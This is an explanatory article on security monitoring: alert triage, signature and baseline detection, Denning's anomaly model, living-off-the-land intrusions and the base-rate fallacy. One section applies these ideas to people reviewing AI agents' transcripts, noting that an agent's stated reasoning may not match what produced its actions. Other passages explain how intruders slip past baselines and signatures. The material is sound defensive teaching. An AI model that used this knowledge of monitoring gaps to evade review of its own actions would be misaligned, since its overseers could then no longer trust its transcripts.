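# Human Review of Automated Security Alerts and Reliance on Known Signatures

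## Alerts, logs and the people who review them

Security monitoring means recording what happens on an organization's computers, searching the records for signs of an attack, and deciding whether those signs come from a real attack or something harmless. Software does the recording and nearly all of the searching, while people make most of the decisions. The records are called logs, and each time-stamped entry describes what a user, program or machine did. When logged activity matches a rule or crosses a threshold, the software raises an alert, which a person should then review.

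Software filters security events before people review them because there are too many for any team to read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, cites practitioner reports of large companies whose central log systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises using software to filter events down to a subset that people can view and analyze. People review that subset because an odd event can have a benign or malicious cause, and the event alone often doesn't show which.

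The people who review and investigate an organization's alerts usually belong to a team called a security operations center (SOC). Thousands of SOCs exist, and no two have quite the same structure, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from MITRE, an American not-for-profit company. At a small college, someone may do this work alongside other duties. A large company may have a whole team under one manager or hire an outside firm.

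A SOC with enough staff commonly divides its analysts into three tiers, which Ndichu and colleagues describe by task. Tier 1 analysts do triage, which means making the first decision on whether to close an alert, investigate it or pass it to a higher tier. Tier 2 analysts investigate the cases that look real. Tier 3 analysts reconstruct what intruders did and also hunt, which means searching the logs for intruders that triggered no alert.

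### One login, followed to the end

In an invented case, someone signs in to a company's network at 03:12 London time on a Tuesday, using the login of Dana, who works in accounts. The sign-in follows six attempts with a wrong password.

The server that checks passwords logs each attempt. On a Windows machine, a failed login is event 4625 and a successful one is event 4624. Both appear in *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). An analyst will need more than the event number. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies from eight other countries, recommends recording an accurate time, ideally to the millisecond, along with identifiers for the device and the session, the network addresses at both ends, the user's ID and any command that ran.

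Dana's login is no cause for concern yet. Nelson and colleagues define an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and they give a login attempt as an example. They reserve "incident" for an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. The remaining steps in the path are meant to determine whether Dana's login is an incident.

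Copies of the seven entries go to a central log system, or SIEM (security information and event management). *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) describes a SIEM as collecting log data from across the network, bringing it together and analyzing it. Analysts then don't have to log in to each machine in turn. Central copies also protect the evidence, since some intruders alter or delete the logs on machines they control. One product may label the address a connection came from "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and clocks are set to different time zones, so the SIEM has to put the entries into a common form before any rule can compare them.

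The SIEM runs its rules over the log entries at regular intervals. One rule looks for several failed logins followed by a success on the same account within ten minutes, because password guessing leaves that pattern. The rule matches, and the SIEM raises an alert. Such a rule is called a signature. It describes a known bad pattern, and the SIEM checks entries against it much as a cashier checks banknotes against a list of stolen serial numbers.

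Software can also flag activity that differs from a baseline, a model of what is normal for a user or machine, built from its past activity or that of its peers. Dana's login might have stood out this way. ASD's ACSC lists logins at unusual hours and from unusual devices as examples of anomalous behavior, along with "impossible travel", where one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time available. It warns that any of these may be legitimate and that a person has to investigate.

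The alert joins a queue, perhaps as a ticket that the SOC's software creates and assigns automatically. Its position in the queue matters a good deal. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, and suggest ranking them by factors such as how critical the affected machine is and how far the activity has progressed. Much less is known about an alert than about an incident, but alerts tend to come with a severity score from the tool that raised them.

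A tier 1 analyst opens the ticket and finds the name of the rule, the account, the times and the addresses. None of this shows who was typing, so the analyst looks for other records. The most useful one often comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR), a monitor on each laptop or server that records program launches, commands run by people or programs, incoming files and new network connections. ASD's ACSC puts EDR logs first in its loose order of priority for the SIEM. MITRE reports that practitioners generally find data from individual machines more informative than network traffic for both detecting and confirming intrusions.

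Suppose the records show that the login came from Dana's own laptop, that a spreadsheet was opened a minute later, and that the staff calendar lists a conference in Singapore, where it was late morning at 03:12 London time. Dana had changed her password the day before and kept typing the old one. The analyst writes a note and closes the alert.

Or suppose the company has never seen the laptop before, and the monitor on a file server shows Dana's account running a tool that lists every other user on the network. The analyst escalates the case to tier 2, which investigates, and if the facts meet the organization's criteria, someone declares an incident. In some SOCs, an automated response system (SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response) will already have disconnected the machine or revoked the password, following a plan written by staff. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured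 system can do the same to an employee doing legitimate work.

The difficult case falls between these two. The login comes from Dana's own laptop and nothing strange follows it, but Dana's calendar shows no trip. While more alerts join the queue, the analyst could call Dana, spend half an hour checking the logs, or dismiss the alert because people sometimes work at three in the morning.

### Where an attack can drop out

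An intruder with Dana's password could have escaped notice at any point on this path. The server may have kept no log, or it may have overwritten the log when storage ran out, as many systems do. Old logs matter because an organization can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, according to US government guidance cited by ASD's ACSC. The log may also have existed but never reached the SIEM. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an organization that copies logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers, which manage accounts and permissions, and so can miss activity on the other two.

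An intrusion may go unnoticed because the intruder entered the right password at the first attempt, at eleven in the morning, so the login matched no rule and did not depart from the baseline. It may also raise an alert that nobody opens before the shift ends, or one that an analyst opens and then closes, thinking the user might be jet-lagged.

These failures look alike from outside, because in each case the company had an intruder and did not respond, but their remedies have little in common. Collecting more logs would cover the two missing servers, but it would not help the analyst who closed a valid alert and might make that analyst's job harder. ASD's ACSC observes that security teams more often collect too much data than too little, which makes effective rules harder to write. Any assessment of a system in which software flags activity and people judge it should therefore ask what gets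 missed and at which step.

Attacks that trigger no alert are particularly difficult to catch because the analyst has nothing to open. ASD's ACSC warns that teams may come to rely on the platform's alerting even where incomplete data or weak rules leave real attacks unflagged. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated system's reports, or its lack of them, without checking. Teams can counter it with threat hunting and with the regular manual review that Nelson and colleagues recommend for the logs of technologies that automated tools cannot monitor well enough.

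### Counting hits and misses

A login may or may not belong to an intruder, and the software may or may not raise an alert, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an imaginary company with 10,000 logins in one day, ten of them by intruders.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's login | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives | 10 |
| Legitimate login | 100 false positives | 9,890 true negatives | 9,990 |
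| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that point to real attacks: 8 out of 108, or about 7%. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert: 8 out of 10, or 80%. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here, since software that never raised an alert at all would be right about 9,990 logins in 10,000. (The table counts every alert on a legitimate login as a false positive. Some of the hundred will have correctly reported something odd but permitted, like Dana's morning in Singapore, and many analysts prefer to call those benign triggers.)

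Precision and recall trade off against each other. A rule that fired after two wrong passwords instead of six might catch one of the missed intruders, but it would also flag many people who had forgotten their passwords over a holiday. Precision is also easier to estimate, because a SOC can use its own closed tickets, provided the verdicts on them are right. It can't estimate recall this way, because the two missed logins never entered the queue. The company may discover them later through a threat hunt or the damage they cause, or it may never discover them.

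Low precision contributes to alert fatigue, in which analysts become less attentive and responsive after receiving many alerts, most of them not worth acting on. Ndichu and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between rules that aim for high recall and the limited number of alerts an analyst can handle. They say analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming the queue by severity, and trusting the tool's severity score more than they should.

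The same survey formally defines fatigue as present when at least one of three measures exceeds what the site tolerates: the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift. The first measure covers mistakes made by analysts, whereas the false positives in the table are mistakes made by the software.

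Under this definition, an analyst could pass on all three measures and still miss every attack. If she closed all 108 alerts unread, she would miss all eight intruders, but she would label no benign alert malicious, leave no alert undecided, and be right 100 times out of 108. Her accuracy wouldn't fall either if she worked that way from the first hour. Measuring what people miss requires counting the real attacks among the alerts they closed, and someone has to identify those attacks independently of the analyst.

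### When the one acting is an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or sending web requests. The log of a run, called its transcript, contains the agent's instructions, its stated reasoning, and each tool call with its result. If a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test, the transcript will contain the request, the agent's stated reasoning about what might be wrong, a command that opens a file, the file's contents, more reasoning, an edit, and so on until the run ends.

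Unlike Dana's analyst, a reviewer of transcripts can therefore read a running explanation alongside the agent's actions. This can help a great deal, but it can also mislead, because the model generates the explanation too, and it may not match what produced the action. The commands and their results are firmer evidence. The ordinary logs kept by the agent's machine and the services it contacts are sometimes firmer still, since they don't depend on what the agent wrote.

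People can judge an agent's actions before or after they take effect. With approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. A refusal prevents the harm altogether, but the person must decide without seeing the consequences, often about a single step in a long run, and the work stops in the meantime. With review afterwards, the reviewer has time to read the whole run and its results, or can read only a sample of runs, but even a correct verdict can only limit the damage and stop the next attempt.

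Nearly all the work in a security operations center (SOC) is reviewing events after they happen. The intruder, for example, was inside Dana's account before there was any alert to open. Findings from SOCs therefore apply more readily to people who read agents' transcripts after a run than to people who click "allow" or "deny" while an agent waits.

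## How signatures and baselines detect, and what each misses

Signatures miss attacks that nobody has described, and baselines miss attacks that look like ordinary activity. An intruder who uses an employee's password and the company's own tools may get past both.

### Writing a signature

A signature is based on an attack that someone has already seen. An analyst studies the malware or the recorded traffic and looks for a feature that recurs in the attack and rarely appears elsewhere. The feature might be a run of bytes, an internet address, a command, or a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Security staff call such traces indicators of compromise, or IOCs. The analyst turns the feature into a rule that detection software can read, tests it on ordinary traffic to see how often it raises false alarms, and publishes it. Other organizations' software downloads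 the rule and checks packets or log entries against it.

Snort, a free program that inspects network traffic, has a large set of public rules. One of the older ones looks for Nmap, a scanning tool that administrators and intruders both use to find out which machines on a network are switched on. Nmap can do this by pinging each address, which means sending a short message and waiting for an answer. Leaving out a reference to an outside database, the rule is:

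```
alert icmp $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"ICMP PING NMAP"; dsize:0; itype:8; classtype:attempted-recon; sid:469; rev:3;)
```

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert icmp` | Raise an alert on a message in ICMP, the protocol that pings use |
| `$EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET any` | The message comes from outside and goes to a machine inside; each organization fills in its own addresses |
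| `msg` | The name that the analyst will see on the alert |
| `dsize:0` | The message contains no data |
| `itype:8` | The message is a request for an answer, not the answer |
| `classtype` | The category, here an attempt to gather information |
| `sid` and `rev` | The rule's number and version |

The rule works because ordinary ping programs pad the message with filler, while the Nmap ping it describes has none. An analyst who gets the alert can open the packet, see that the message is empty, and know exactly why the rule fired.

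But Nmap also has an option that adds random data to its messages, and a scan with even one byte of it no longer matches the signature. Without `dsize:0`, the signature would catch that scan, along with every other ping from outside, including those from a service that the company pays to check that its website is up. A broader signature generally catches more variants of the attack and more of the harmless activity that resembles them.

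Rules for logs have the same problem. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with other agencies from the US and four allied countries, gives the example of `ntdsutil`. Administrators use this Windows tool to maintain the database that holds a company's accounts, and intruders use it to copy that database. The tool accepts abbreviations, so `ac i ntds` does the same thing as `activate instance ntds`, but a rule that searches for the full phrase misses the short one. A rule that fired whenever anyone ran `ntdsutil` would catch both, but it would also flag administrators' legitimate work. CISA warns against even broader rules such as `CommandLine=*`, which matches any command.

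Broadening a signature does little to detect an attack that nobody has studied. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm, describes a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software. At least four groups of attackers probably exploited it before SAP issued a patch in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards. A signature written on the day of the patch would have come too late for the first four groups but could have caught the other six. In a post summarizing the firm's findings, also titled *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch exists.

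### Denning's model

Baselines can detect an attack without a description of it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at SRI International, a California research institute, set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her premise was that people who exploit a weakness in a system use the system abnormally. Software that compares activity with a record of normal use could then catch them, even if nobody knew about the weakness.

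The method starts with a measure, and Denning proposed three kinds: a count of events in a given period, such as wrong passwords per minute; the time between two related events; and the amount of a resource that a user or program consumes. The software then builds a profile from past values of the measure and sends an alert when a new value falls too far from the profile. She listed several ways to define "too far", including a fixed limit, a limit based on averages, and models of which event usually follows which. The limit based on averages is the easiest to follow by hand.

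Take Dana from accounts, and let the measure be the number of files that her account opens on the company's file server each day. Over eight working days the counts are 50, 40, 70, 20, 40, 90, 50 and 40. They add up to 400, so the mean is 50. The standard deviation, which describes how widely the counts scatter around the mean, comes from squaring each day's distance from 50, averaging the squares (400), and taking the square root (20). The software raises an alert when a new count *x* satisfies

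|*x* − mean| > *d* × standard deviation

where *d* is a number that someone has to choose. With *d* = 3, the upper limit is 50 + 3 × 20 = 110. On the ninth day the account opens 170 files, six standard deviations above the mean, and the alert goes out.

Denning justified the formula with Chebyshev's inequality, which states that in any distribution, at most 1/*d*² of the values can lie *d* or more standard deviations from the mean. This gives at most one day in nine for *d* = 3 and one in sixteen for *d* = 4. These are worst cases. If the counts followed a bell curve, only about one day in 370 would fall outside three standard deviations, but people's work rarely follows one because of month ends, holidays and colleagues who are off sick. A smaller *d* catches smaller thefts but raises more false alerts. At *d* = 1.5 the limit falls to 80, and one of the eight ordinary days used to build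 the profile would have raised an alert.

The alert on the ninth day shows that Dana's account opened 170 files, where 50 is usual, but not why. An intruder may be copying the accounts folder, or Dana may be preparing for an audit on Thursday. Denning left open whether software could distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from all the others.

Malicious activity can also look normal. An intruder who opens only the payroll file adds just one to the day's count, so no choice of *d* will catch it. Another measure might, such as the first time an account opens a given folder. But each added measure brings its own unusual days, and an employee who is ordinary on one measure will be unusual on another.

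### Baselines that move, and baselines with an intruder inside

Dana's work will change. If she takes over a colleague's clients and starts opening 120 files a day, a fixed profile will raise an alert every day until someone updates it. This is called drift, and the usual remedy is to update the profile continually by dropping old days as new ones come in or, as Denning suggested, by giving recent days more weight.

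A profile that follows Dana will also follow an intruder. Suppose the software always uses the last eight days, and the intruder, who knows or guesses this, wants to open 170 files without raising an alert. On the first day the account's total is 105, just under the limit of 110. The new count replaces the oldest, and the limit rises to 138. On the second day the total is 135, and the limit rises to about 177. On the third day the account opens 170 files and nothing happens. It took two days of patience to make normal the count that would have raised an alert at the start. A longer window slows this down, at the cost of more false alarms each time someone's job changes. (The baseline of an AI agent can drift overnight, when its developer replaces the model.)

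The problem is worse if the intruder arrives before the learning starts. Suppose an intruder uses Dana's account to copy 100 files a day throughout the eight days. The mean is now 150, the standard deviation is still 20, and the upper limit is 210, so the software treats the theft as Dana's normal behavior. If the intruder leaves and Dana opens her usual 50 files, her count is five standard deviations below the mean, and the SOC gets its first alert after the theft has stopped.

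Intruders often stay long enough to affect a baseline. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days between break-in and discovery across Mandiant's 2025 cases, but 122 days for espionage. The figure is nearly 400 days for some intrusions using a program called BRICKSTORM, which runs on network equipment that ordinary monitoring tools can't cover. Organizations commonly keep logs for 90 days, so in at least half of the espionage cases, a baseline built from those logs on the day of discovery would cover only days when an intruder was somewhere on the network. Comparing Dana with other accountants would help, provided the intruder isn't using their accounts too.

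### Why the research stayed in the laboratory

For more than twenty years after Denning's paper, researchers built increasingly elaborate anomaly detectors, many using machine learning, but hardly anyone ran them on a working network. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who built network monitoring systems in Berkeley, tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that intrusion detection was a different and harder problem than recommending products or filtering spam, where machine learning was already doing well.

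A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and it sorts each new message by which it resembles more. An anomaly detector usually has examples of normal activity only, and must treat anything that doesn't resemble them as suspect. That works if the examples cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" in the title of Sommer and Paxson's paper. A real network isn't closed, because new and harmless activity keeps turning up. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that its traffic can vary wildly from one hour to the next without anything being wrong.

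Errors also do more harm in attack detection than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, even a small error rate can fill the queue with false alarms. A detector would therefore have to make far fewer errors than a shop's recommender to be useful.

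They also described what they called the semantic gap. The detector reports that something deviates from the norm, but the analyst needs to know what the deviation means for the organization. Dana's 170 files are a mild case, since a person can understand the measure. A single score that a model computes from hundreds of features of network traffic is much harder for the analyst to interpret.

Sommer and Paxson's last objection was to how researchers tested their detectors. Companies don't like to share their traffic because it is full of private data, so researchers kept using the same few public collections, some of them from simulated networks of the late 1990s. A good score on these was weak evidence that a detector would work on a live network. Sommer and Paxson still wanted people to pursue machine learning, but recommended picking a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and working out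 what a detector responds to, and why, before trusting its score.

Anomaly detection has since become standard official advice and a standard product. CISA's guidance recommends software, such as machine-learning models, that continually compares logs with baselines, and it points readers to the anomaly detection in cloud providers' security services. Products for user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) profile individual accounts and machines. This is a narrower task than judging all of a network's traffic, and the data is better because monitors on each machine can record the actual commands. Both changes are in the direction that Sommer and Paxson recommended. On the semantic gap, CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) claims that the company's AI agents now bring up relevant context during investigations, though this is a vendor's description of its own product.

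Detection errors are still a problem. CISA's list of priorities puts reducing alert noise right after baselines and automation, and the agencies warn that nothing on the list is foolproof. The gap between research and practice also hasn't quite closed. CISA's red teams, which break into networks to test them, found that many of the organizations they assessed had no security baselines at all, a more basic obstacle than any in the 2010 paper.

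### Intruders who bring nothing with them

Signatures work best against things an attacker brings, such as a malicious file or a server with a known address. Some intruders bring nothing and instead sign in with a valid password and use programs the company has already installed, a practice known as living off the land (the "LOTL" in CISA's title).

One favorite of intruders is PsExec, which lets an administrator run commands on other Windows machines. Its hash and digital signature are the same whoever runs it, so a rule that checks only the file can't distinguish an intruder from an administrator. Blocking it would stop administrators from using it too. CISA's red teams have found organizations that made overly broad exceptions for PsExec because administrators regularly use it. The red teams routinely use publicly known techniques of this kind and report that defenders rarely detect them.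 CISA doesn't quantify "rarely", and its teams are presumably more skilled than the average intruder.

An intruder may need only ordinary programs, as a case in CrowdStrike's report shows. Criminals CrowdStrike calls CHATTY SPIDER phoned an employee of an American law firm and persuaded the employee to grant them access through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. Less than three minutes later, they had downloaded and started WinSCP, a file-transfer program. The firm's firewall blocked its connection. Ten seconds after that, they opened Google Drive instead, and about four minutes into the intrusion they began moving files there. CrowdStrike says its hunters spotted them before they had finished. Many people use each of these programs legitimately, so the hunters must have recognized the intrusion from the combination of who ran the programs, in what order, and on which files.

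CISA's advice on baselines is to choose a small set of administrative tools, log their use in detail, and block or alert on all others. For each privileged account, the organization should know which tools and commands the owner normally uses, at what hours and on which machines. The baseline should also include the order of events, because a series of programs that normally starts when someone logs in may be suspicious at another time of day. The security team may not know all of this. CISA found security teams working apart from the IT staff, who could have told them what normal administration looks like.

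Published figures on how common such intrusions are seem to disagree badly. CrowdStrike classed 82% of its detections in 2025 as malware-free, up from 51% in 2020 and rising every year. Mandiant traced only 9% of its 2025 investigations to stolen credentials, down from 16% the year before. Security Point Break (2026), a security news site, reports a similar fall in Verizon's yearly study of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Credential abuse was the starting point for 13% of them, while the share that started with attacks on software flaws rose from 20% to 31%. Verizon attributes part of the fall in credential abuse to a change in how it sorts cases.

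These figures mostly measure different things. Mandiant and Verizon counted how intruders got in, while CrowdStrike counted what its software detected at any stage. An intruder who breaks in through a software flaw and then uses only built-in tools adds to both Verizon's 31% and CrowdStrike's 82%. Mandiant's 9% also leaves out people who obtained a valid login by trickery. Mandiant lists voice phishing separately, at 11%, and that category includes callers who talked a help desk into resetting an employee's password. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), cites Verizon's finding that in 83% of the incidents where intruders gained extra permissions once inside, they did so without exploiting a software flaw.

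The 82% is a share of detections by one vendor's product, so it would rise if the product got better at noticing odd behavior, even if intruders did nothing new. "Malware-free" also doesn't imply that the intruder used a valid account. The nearest figure for valid accounts, CrowdStrike's 35%, covers only cloud incidents. It's safe to say that intruders commonly do much of their work without malware, but none of these sources reports the share of intrusions that used only valid accounts and legitimate tools from beginning to end.

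### Writing down what is allowed

In a third approach, specification-based detection, someone writes down what a program or account is allowed to do, and the software raises an alert on anything else. This requires neither a description of the attack nor a history of past activity. Calvin Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt developed the approach in the 1990s for Unix programs that run with special privileges. They specified each program's intended behavior and then searched the logs for operations that violated it.

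Suppose a company has an automated account that exists only to back up the payroll folder. Its specification might allow it only to run between one and two in the morning, from one particular server, and to read that folder and write to the backup disk. If the account signs in to a laptop at half past one, the software raises an alert, even on the account's first night. An attacker can't shift these limits by changing the account's behavior gradually. An intruder who was there from the start gains nothing either, unless whoever wrote the specification copied what the account was already doing.

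CISA recommends something similar for automated accounts, whose activity should stay within set hours, machines and user accounts. It also recommends application allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run. Some of its advice on baselines consists of specifications that don't require a mean or a standard deviation. For example, CISA argues that an account with administrator rights over the whole network should never log in to anything except the servers that manage accounts, and that a typical business user will never open a command prompt.

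Most of the work is in writing the specification and keeping it up to date. A backup account's job can be described in a sentence, while Dana's would need a long description that would be out of date within days. This makes it tempting to write a broad specification. CISA found organizations that trusted every internet address belonging to a large cloud provider, although anyone, including an attacker, can rent those addresses. Specifications also miss harm done through activity they allow. If the intruder uses the backup account at half past one, from the right server, to read the payroll folder, there will be no alert.

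### Should baselines replace signatures?

In one heading, Kutscher urges defenders to move from static indicators to behavioral anomaly detection. Taken alone, the heading suggests that signatures are obsolete, and there is a reasonable case for that view. Attackers easily change their addresses and file names, they write malware that exists only in a machine's memory, and most of what CrowdStrike detects contains no malware to match. Staff could also use the time they spend on signatures to learn what normal activity looks like.

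The text under the heading is more moderate, arguing only that relying solely on static indicators is no longer enough. M-Trends makes the same point about malware signatures. This supports adding baselines to signatures. CISA likewise faults organizations that rely predominantly on discrete indicators, and presents behavior analytics as a way to catch what traditional tools may miss. It wants organizations to adopt as many of its measures as they can, because the measures work in combination.

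Mandiant's own figures are a good reason to keep signatures. Criminals increasingly specialize, so one group breaks in with everyday malware and hands the access to a second group, which brings the ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Ransomware groups got in through another group's earlier compromise in 30% of operations, twice the share of the year before. Kutscher therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as high-priority warnings of a second intrusion. Signatures are good at producing these alerts, so an organization that dropped its signatures could lose the warning that is easiest to get.

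The two methods also fail for different reasons. A contaminated baseline has no effect on a signature, and a reworded command has no effect on a count of files. Denning's colleagues at SRI seem to have drawn this conclusion early, since IDES, the prototype they built on her model, had a second component for known weaknesses and intrusion scenarios. Still, nobody at CISA, Mandiant or CrowdStrike reports having run signatures, baselines and a combination of the two on the same traffic and counted what each one missed. The case for combining them rests on experience and on the logic of how each works. (Two of the three also sell detection.)

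Combining signatures and baselines involves a trade-off between missed intruders and false alarms. In a hypothetical case with ten intruders, signatures catch five and raise 40 false alarms, while a baseline catches six and raises 200. Three of the intruders and ten of the false alarms are flagged by both. If the SOC reviews every alert from either method, it catches eight intruders but has to go through 230 false alarms. If it reviews only activity that both methods flag, it has ten false alarms but catches only three intruders, fewer than with either method alone. Reviewing every alert suits a SOC with spare analysts, but few SOCs have them.

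Combining the two methods often works better because each covers gaps in the other. A signature for `ntdsutil` alone fires on every administrator who maintains the accounts database, and a baseline of Dana's file counts doesn't track database activity. CISA suggests learning how each tool like `ntdsutil` is normally used, perhaps always by one person or always with the same command, and raising an alert when it runs in any other way. The signature limits alerts to a tool that intruders favor, and the baseline filters out the people who run it every week. This combination still misses an intruder who has stolen one of those people's passwords and runs the usual command at the usual hour.

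## Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

When attacks are rare, most alerts can be false even if the detector almost never flags harmless activity. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, published the standard explanation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and added a review of test results in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

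Axelsson's medical example most clearly shows the fallacy named in both titles. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. If a clinic tests a million people, it finds 99 of the 100 who are sick but also gets positive results for 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, and Axelsson admits the answer surprised him too.

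### A million records and two intrusions

Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a few tens of workstations, and one security officer who probably had other duties. Its computers log about a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of the traces intruders leave. The base rate of intrusion records is therefore 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

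What the officer needs to know is precision, the share of alerts that point to real attacks. Let *I* mean that a record belongs to an intrusion and *A* that it raises an alert, and let P(I | A) be the probability of *I* given *A*. By Bayes' rule,

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / P(A)

The top of the fraction is the share of all records that belong to an intrusion and also raise an alert. The bottom is the share that raise an alert for any reason. Every record is either part of an intrusion or harmless (¬I), so the bottom splits in two:

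P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(¬I) × P(A | ¬I)]

Here P(A | I) is recall, and P(A | ¬I) is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless records that raise an alert. With perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is

0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

All 20 intrusive records raise alerts, and so do about 10 of the 999,980 harmless ones, so two thirds of the alerts are real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the harmless records raise about 1,000 alerts, and only 2% of all alerts are real.

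| False alarm rate | Precision, recall 100% | Precision, recall 70% | Alerts a day, recall 100% | Hours of review at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% | 30 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% | 120 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% | 1,020 | 85 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 0.14% | 10,020 | 835 |

Precision falls only slightly when recall drops by almost a third, but it falls sharply with each tenfold rise in the false alarm rate, because recall applies to 20 records and the false alarm rate applies to nearly a million. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on how well it suppresses false alarms. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would log more records and intrusions probably wouldn't increase at the same rate.

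Because intrusions are rare, when a detector raises no alert, there is nearly always no intrusion. This would be true even if the detector missed every intrusion.

The table's five minutes per alert matches the rate of 12 alerts an hour that Erbacher (2022) assumes for an analyst in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson's lone officer would have 85 hours of alerts to review every day. For comparison, *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of security operations, puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at close to 1,000.

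### When nobody can open every alert

At five minutes each, one analyst gets through 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift. To see what this limit does, count every ten log records as one event, so that Axelsson's site has 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks, and each attack raises at most one alert. Over fifty days there are 100 attacks. Suppose the analyst opens alerts in random order, ignores those she has no time for, and recognizes 90% of the real attacks she opens. The site can choose among three settings of its detector:

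| Setting | Recall | False alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share opened | Attacks caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 1 in 2,000 | 51 | 100% | 54 |
| Medium | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 102 | 94% | 68 |
| Loose | 90% | 1 in 200 | 502 | 19% | 15 |

The loose setting flags 90 of the 100 attacks, more than either of the other settings, but the analyst catches only 15. When the queue is longer than she can handle, the number of attacks she catches per day is 96 × precision × 0.9, so she catches fewer attacks when precision falls.

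This drop comes from assuming that the analyst opens alerts in random order. If the software ranked alerts well by how suspicious they were, the extra alerts from the loose setting would land at the bottom of the queue. The analyst would open much the same 96 as before and lose nothing. In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) looked for emails that trick particular employees into giving up their passwords. They found that standard anomaly detection would need at least nine times as many alerts as their scoring method to detect the same number of attacks. According to a summary of their work, *Detecting credential spearphishing attacks in enterprise settings* (2017), they kept to a budget of ten alerts a day, with a false positive rate of 0.004%. Over the 370 million emails they searched, that rate still comes to nearly 15,000 false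 alarms.

Ranking doesn't help if people get worse at judging alerts as the queue grows. Suppose the site hires a second analyst, so that every one of the 102 alerts from the medium setting gets opened. If accuracy stays at 90%, the analysts catch 72 attacks. If the longer queue makes them hurried or cynical and accuracy drops to 60%, they catch 48, fewer than the 54 that one analyst caught with the strict setting. The medium setting catches fewer attacks than the strict one whenever its accuracy falls below 67.5%. Since no alert goes unopened, this shortfall comes entirely from the assumption that a longer queue lowers accuracy.

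Axelsson similarly assumed that low precision would teach the officer to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Later experiments have measured how false alarms affect people's responses, but staffing models often omit this effect. *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020) gives each analyst a fixed speed and error rate, and accounts for tiredness only by capping hours at 12.

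A simulation seems to show that reviewing more alerts makes detection worse. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modeled three layers of detectors that together flag 98.4% of attacks, and an analyst who recognizes 90% of the attacks she reviews. The system stops 97.1% of attacks when she reviews 12% of alerts, but only 88.5% when she reviews all of them.

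Detection declines with more review because the model treats every unreviewed alert as a successful automatic response, so analysts can only lower detection, by wrongly clearing real attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption drives the decline. If unopened alerts stayed in the queue, as they do in many SOCs, the same figures would mean that about 11% of attacks were stopped at 12% review and 88.5% at full review. About seven in eight alerts in the simulation are false before review, even with a base rate of 2%, a thousand times Axelsson's, so automatically blocking all of them would mostly block people doing their jobs.

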